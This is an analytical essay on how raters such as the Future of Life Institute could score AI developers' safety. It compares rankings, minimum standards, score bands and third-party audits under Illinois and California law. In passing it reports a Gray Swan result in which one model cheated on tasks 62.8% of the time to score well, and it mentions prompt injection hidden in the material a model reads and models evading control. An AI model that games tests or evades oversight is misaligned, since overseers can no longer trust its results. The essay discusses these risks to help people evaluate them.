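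Comparisons also help show how safe a developer can reasonably be expected to be, which nobody yet knows. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a safeguard, its rivals can no longer easily claim that it is impractical. Anthropic scored 75% in their assessment for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. The other companies could copy that arrangement now. Comparisons help less where every company is weak. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it will accept, so even the best one is a poor model.

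One argument against ranking is that companies supply much of the evidence themselves, so an honest company would lose places to any rival that exaggerates.

Raters may still want to publish ranks because people notice them. AFP's report on the summer 2026 index, published in Digital Journal, was headlined *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), but the summary below the headline called the index a "safety ranking" and named Anthropic as the top scorer. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Customers and investors can also use a ranking without knowing what a score of 2.3 means. If nobody can say what the right standard is, competition with rivals may be the most useful pressure available.

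A ranking puts the best company first even when the whole group is unsafe. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Anthropic's plan for existential safety "sensible but entirely inadequate", yet no company received a better grade in that domain. Reviewers also worried about "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A ranking makes this easy, because the top company can truthfully advertise that it came first, however unsafe the group is.

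### The summer 2026 results under other rules

Who succeeds depends heavily on which rule is used. The table applies six rules to the same nine sets of grades, counting a C as 2 and a B as 3.

| Rule | Who succeeds now | What would change the result next year |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Anthropic | OpenAI gains more than 0.38 on Anthropic |
| Badge for the top four of nine | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Z.ai gains more than 0.44 on Meta |
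| Overall score of at least C | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind loses 0.02, or Meta gains 0.68 |
| Overall score of at least B | Nobody | Anthropic gains 0.34 |
| At least D in every domain | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind slips in existential safety, or Meta improves in its two weakest domains |
| Largest gain since December 2025 | Meta | Every company starts again from its latest score |

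Meta would receive a "top-half" badge with a D+. If the institute rounded half of the nine companies up to five, Z.ai would also receive one with a D-. Buyers would probably read the badge as a mark of quality, although both companies scored below a C.

If all nine scores fell by 0.1 next year, the order and the badges would stay the same, but Google DeepMind would drop below C, leaving only two companies at or above that floor. Readers could see the general decline from the floor but not from the ranking.

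Anthropic could score zero for existential safety and still rank first, because its D+ in that domain contributes less than 0.3 to its overall score and it leads OpenAI by 0.38. Under the rule that requires at least a D in every domain, Anthropic would no longer pass with a zero.

Meta's incentives differ just as much. It has no close rival above or below it, so a better score would probably not change its rank. To reach an overall C, it would need about four more grade points across the six domains, for instance two-thirds of a grade in each. But it could get at least a D in every domain by improving only current harms, where it has a D-, and existential safety, where it has an F. Those two changes would raise its overall score by at most 0.22. It could raise that score about as much by moving from a D+ to a B- in information sharing, much of which involves publishing documents and signing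 agreements. The domain floor would reward only the improvements in current harms and existential safety, where Meta's results are worst.

A prize for improvement gives a low scorer a reason to start work, which neither first place nor a minimum standard far above its current score does. Meta would have won such a prize. But the prize would also put a D+ company in the headlines as a winner, so a rater should not give it on its own.

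### A minimum before any rank

A rater that combines ranks and fixed standards has to decide which requirements companies must meet before they are ranked. An overall grade of C is a poor minimum, because a company can reach it with strong disclosure and weak plans. Google DeepMind would also probably fall below it if two reviewers marked the company a third of a grade lower. Requirements that an outsider can check are more reliable.

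The level of a fixed standard matters a lot. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) would meet a requirement to publish a safety framework. None would meet a requirement to run controlled trials of whether their current flagship model helps people cause serious harm. The easier requirement would give the leading companies no reason to improve. The harder one might seem so far out of reach that companies would try less hard, as participants did in the earlier experiment with hospital physicians when they faced a single high threshold.

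A rater could therefore set several minimum standards and announce dates for the higher ones. It might require a published framework now and trials on flagship models two years later. The rater could start with the law. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a list of relevant provisions from the European Union's code of practice and from the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but told them to treat the list as background, not as grading thresholds. Turning the most important provisions into a minimum standard would take little extra research.

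One objection to a floor is that companies may do the minimum and advertise that they passed, but a ranking above the floor gives them some reason to continue. A second objection is that a floor based on American and European law would suit Chinese companies badly, since they mostly follow their own government's standards. The rater could require a practice rather than a specific document, and accept a filing to a Chinese regulator if outsiders can read it and it covers the same risks.

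### Bands instead of places

Among companies above the floor, the rater should give separate places only when the gap between two companies is larger than the disagreement among reviewers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, in fifth and sixth place, are 0.01 apart. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in the sixth, governance, but it ranks lower because of differences too small to show in the letter grades.

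The institute doesn't publish its reviewers' individual grades, so we can only guess how wide a band should be. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two-thirds of a letter. If their errors are independent, the gap between two overall scores has a standard error of 0.20, and a gap must be about 0.40 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Among companies ranked next to each other, only Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and Z.ai, are that far apart. The nine companies then form three bands: the top three, Meta alone and the remaining five. If reviewers disagree only half as much, a gap above 0.20 is enough to separate two bands, and there are six bands. The institute could show which width is right by publishing the spread of grades without naming reviewers.

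Bands weaken the incentive to overtake a close rival, which is the main benefit of a ranking. They can also group developers whose scores clearly differ. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are 0.65 apart, well beyond chance on these assumptions, but share a band because OpenAI lies between them. Printing the scores beside the bands would let readers see this. Without bands, though, the rater would be telling customers that fifth place is better than sixth when it can't know that.

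### No trading one domain against another

An average lets a company offset a failure in one domain with strength in another. That is reasonable for some qualities of a restaurant, but good whistleblowing rules do not make up for having no way to control a dangerous model.

Several industries refuse such trades, and Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes the same for AI. The proposal would give each use of an AI system five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of audit. In high-risk settings, a regulator would approve the system only if

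lowest of the five scores ≥ required threshold

The regulator could also set a separate threshold for each score. Saparning compares this with aviation, where a mechanically sound aircraft can be grounded because its paperwork is incomplete. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must clear the threshold, so a system with a good score can still fail if that score is too uncertain.

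That last rule would be strict if applied to the nine developers' overall scores. With the reviewer disagreement assumed above, the margin of error on each overall score is about 0.28. Google DeepMind's 2.01 would miss a floor of C, and OpenAI's 2.28 would be almost exactly on the line. Saparning wrote the rule for deciding whether to permit the use of a particular system, where a wrong approval can lead to deaths. A public scorecard needs less caution and could mark such results as uncertain.

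If a high grade in one domain can't make up for a failure in another, one badly measured domain can decide the whole rating. Failure would matter most in existential safety, but grades in that domain also depend most on the reviewer's views. The minimum standard there should rest on a few facts that reviewers can agree on, such as whether the company has published a plan and whether it monitors its own use of its models for signs that the models are evading control. Reviewers can then grade the quality of the plan separately.

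Test results are also a reason to avoid averages. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker uses 17 sets of tests on models that act with some independence. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to score well without doing the task 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two Google results come from different models, so a scorecard for companies also needs a rule on which models count. If a rater grades only the newest flagship, a company can keep selling a weaker model without affecting its grade.

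### New tests, kept secret until use

Developers can train a model on any safety test they have seen, so raters need fresh questions. When raters send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives a copy. Those questions may therefore stay secret only until their first use, unless the developer agrees not to keep them.

Changing the questions each year makes it harder to follow a trend. Evaluators can check whether the difficulty has changed by giving last year's and this year's questions to an older model that anyone can download and that was released before either set was written. Suppose a developer's latest model breaks the rules on 2% of last year's questions and 10% of this year's. If the older model breaks them on 6% of both, the two sets are probably about equally hard, and the developer may have prepared for last year's. If the older model goes from 6% to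 14%, the new set is harder and the developer's result isn't suspicious. The check is imperfect because some questions may be harder for one kind of model than for another.

Companies can fairly object that they cannot check a secret test for mistakes. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found many faulty tests by inspecting them. A rater can publish each set of tests after use, correct the affected scores and write a new set. This costs money every year, and a rater who takes that money from developers has a conflict of interest. Gray Swan, which developed 12 new sets of safety tests with Nvidia and also tests Nvidia's models, says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

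### When a company says nothing

A scorecard needs a rule for missing answers, and the rater should announce it before sending out any questions. The simplest rule that doesn't reward silence is to keep every company in the results and give no credit for an unanswered question unless public evidence answers it. The scorecard should also mark the answer as missing, so readers can tell an undisclosed practice from a bad one. In Saparning's proposal, missing evidence leads to refusal or human review.

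A company may have good reasons for secrecy, because details of how it protects its models from theft would help thieves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. An auditor could inspect the security details in private and publish only a conclusion. Companies would then have less excuse for giving no evidence.

### Level, trend and rank together

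The next table shows how the summer 2026 results might look with these choices. The bands use the wider margin of 0.40.

| Company | Published a safety framework | Overall score | Change since December 2025 | Domains graded F | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | −0.01 | 0 | 1st–3rd |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | −0.03 | 0 | 1st–3rd |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | −0.07 | 0 | 1st–3rd |
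| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | +0.22 | 1 | 4th |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | −0.24 | 3 | 5th–9th |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | Still D- | 2 | 5th–9th |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | −0.52 | 3 | 5th–9th |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | −0.55 | 4 | 5th–9th |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | New | 5 | 5th–9th |

These results show that Meta is improving from a low level and that xAI has a framework but fails in half the domains. Reporting only that the leaders "stay on top" would hide the fact that their scores barely moved. If the minimum standard were a published framework, the rater would rank only the five companies that have one and list the other four separately.

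Combining ranks and fixed standards makes a scorecard more complex. Journalists may still report only who came first, and a busy buyer may want a single letter grade. Trends can also mislead if the questions change. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) said in its headline that AI companies' transparency had plummeted, and mentioned only near the end that Stanford's index had changed its criteria. A rater could prevent some of this confusion by calculating the trend from the questions that both editions share. The Future of Life Institute could do this easily for the last two editions of its own index, which have 35 indicators in common.

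### Where verified evidence could come from

None of these rules helps much if the underlying claims are false. Raters have no power to enter a company and inspect its records, so they depend on others who do.

Illinois has gone furthest, with a law its governor signed in July 2026 that requires the largest developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the 10²⁶ threshold (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The company must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. Missing an audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

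The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls and describe the auditor's conflicts of interest. All of this could help a rater who now has to take a company's word for its procedures.

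An audit of this kind measures a company largely against its own framework. Suppose one company promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. The auditor would report a deviation at the first and none at the second, even though the first did far more testing. A scorecard should therefore grade what each company promises and show separately whether the auditor found that it kept those promises. Combining the two into one grade would reward companies for promising little.

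The auditors' independence is also in doubt. Under the engrossed text, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, which addresses the auditors' competence but not their incentives.

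Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the reform combined several changes, the trial cannot show which mattered most. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers a shared fee to administer the law. A similar fund could pay auditors if lawmakers stopped companies from choosing their own.

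California has regulated the auditors instead. Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary higher tier of state-approved verification organisations. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open the register by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not check AI systems for compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for the same matter at the company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the register law, said the state could not let the industry "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

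California doesn't require any developer to have an audit, though an audit may reduce a company's legal liability. The two states' laws could therefore complement each other, with Illinois creating demand for audits and California setting rules for auditors. The Illinois audits start a year before California's original deadline, but on 18 September California's governor ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because it feared a separate Californian standard while national and international ones were still developing. If standards differed, two clean audits might not be comparable on a scorecard.

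Outside evaluators could also work inside the companies. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to allowing this, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. California's governor has also raised the idea of placing state-approved verifiers at the leading developers. Evaluators inside a company could catch problems that arise too early for today's outside tests. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its external testing finished only after the company had begun broad internal use.

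The two pledges are voluntary, and their value to a rater depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and are free to publish bad results. In its 2026 survey, the institute already asks about each outside tester's financial ties to the developer, its role in the developer's governance and how much it depends on the developer's business. Printing those answers beside the test results would help readers decide how much to trust the results. If only two companies admit evaluators, a rater also should not penalise them for problems that nobody had a chance to find at the others. It could give the two companies credit for allowing access and record the other companies' internal practices as unverified.

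The White House accord of 29 September has more signatories, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, including five of the nine companies in the index if Google DeepMind is counted as part of Google. A scorecard should give a company little credit for signing and hold back the rest until outsiders can read an auditor's report.

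Some protection against false claims will come before the audits. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists a ban, starting in January 2027, on materially false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with safety frameworks. Raters will still have to find the false statements, but a company that exaggerates in a public document will then risk legal consequences as well as a lower grade.
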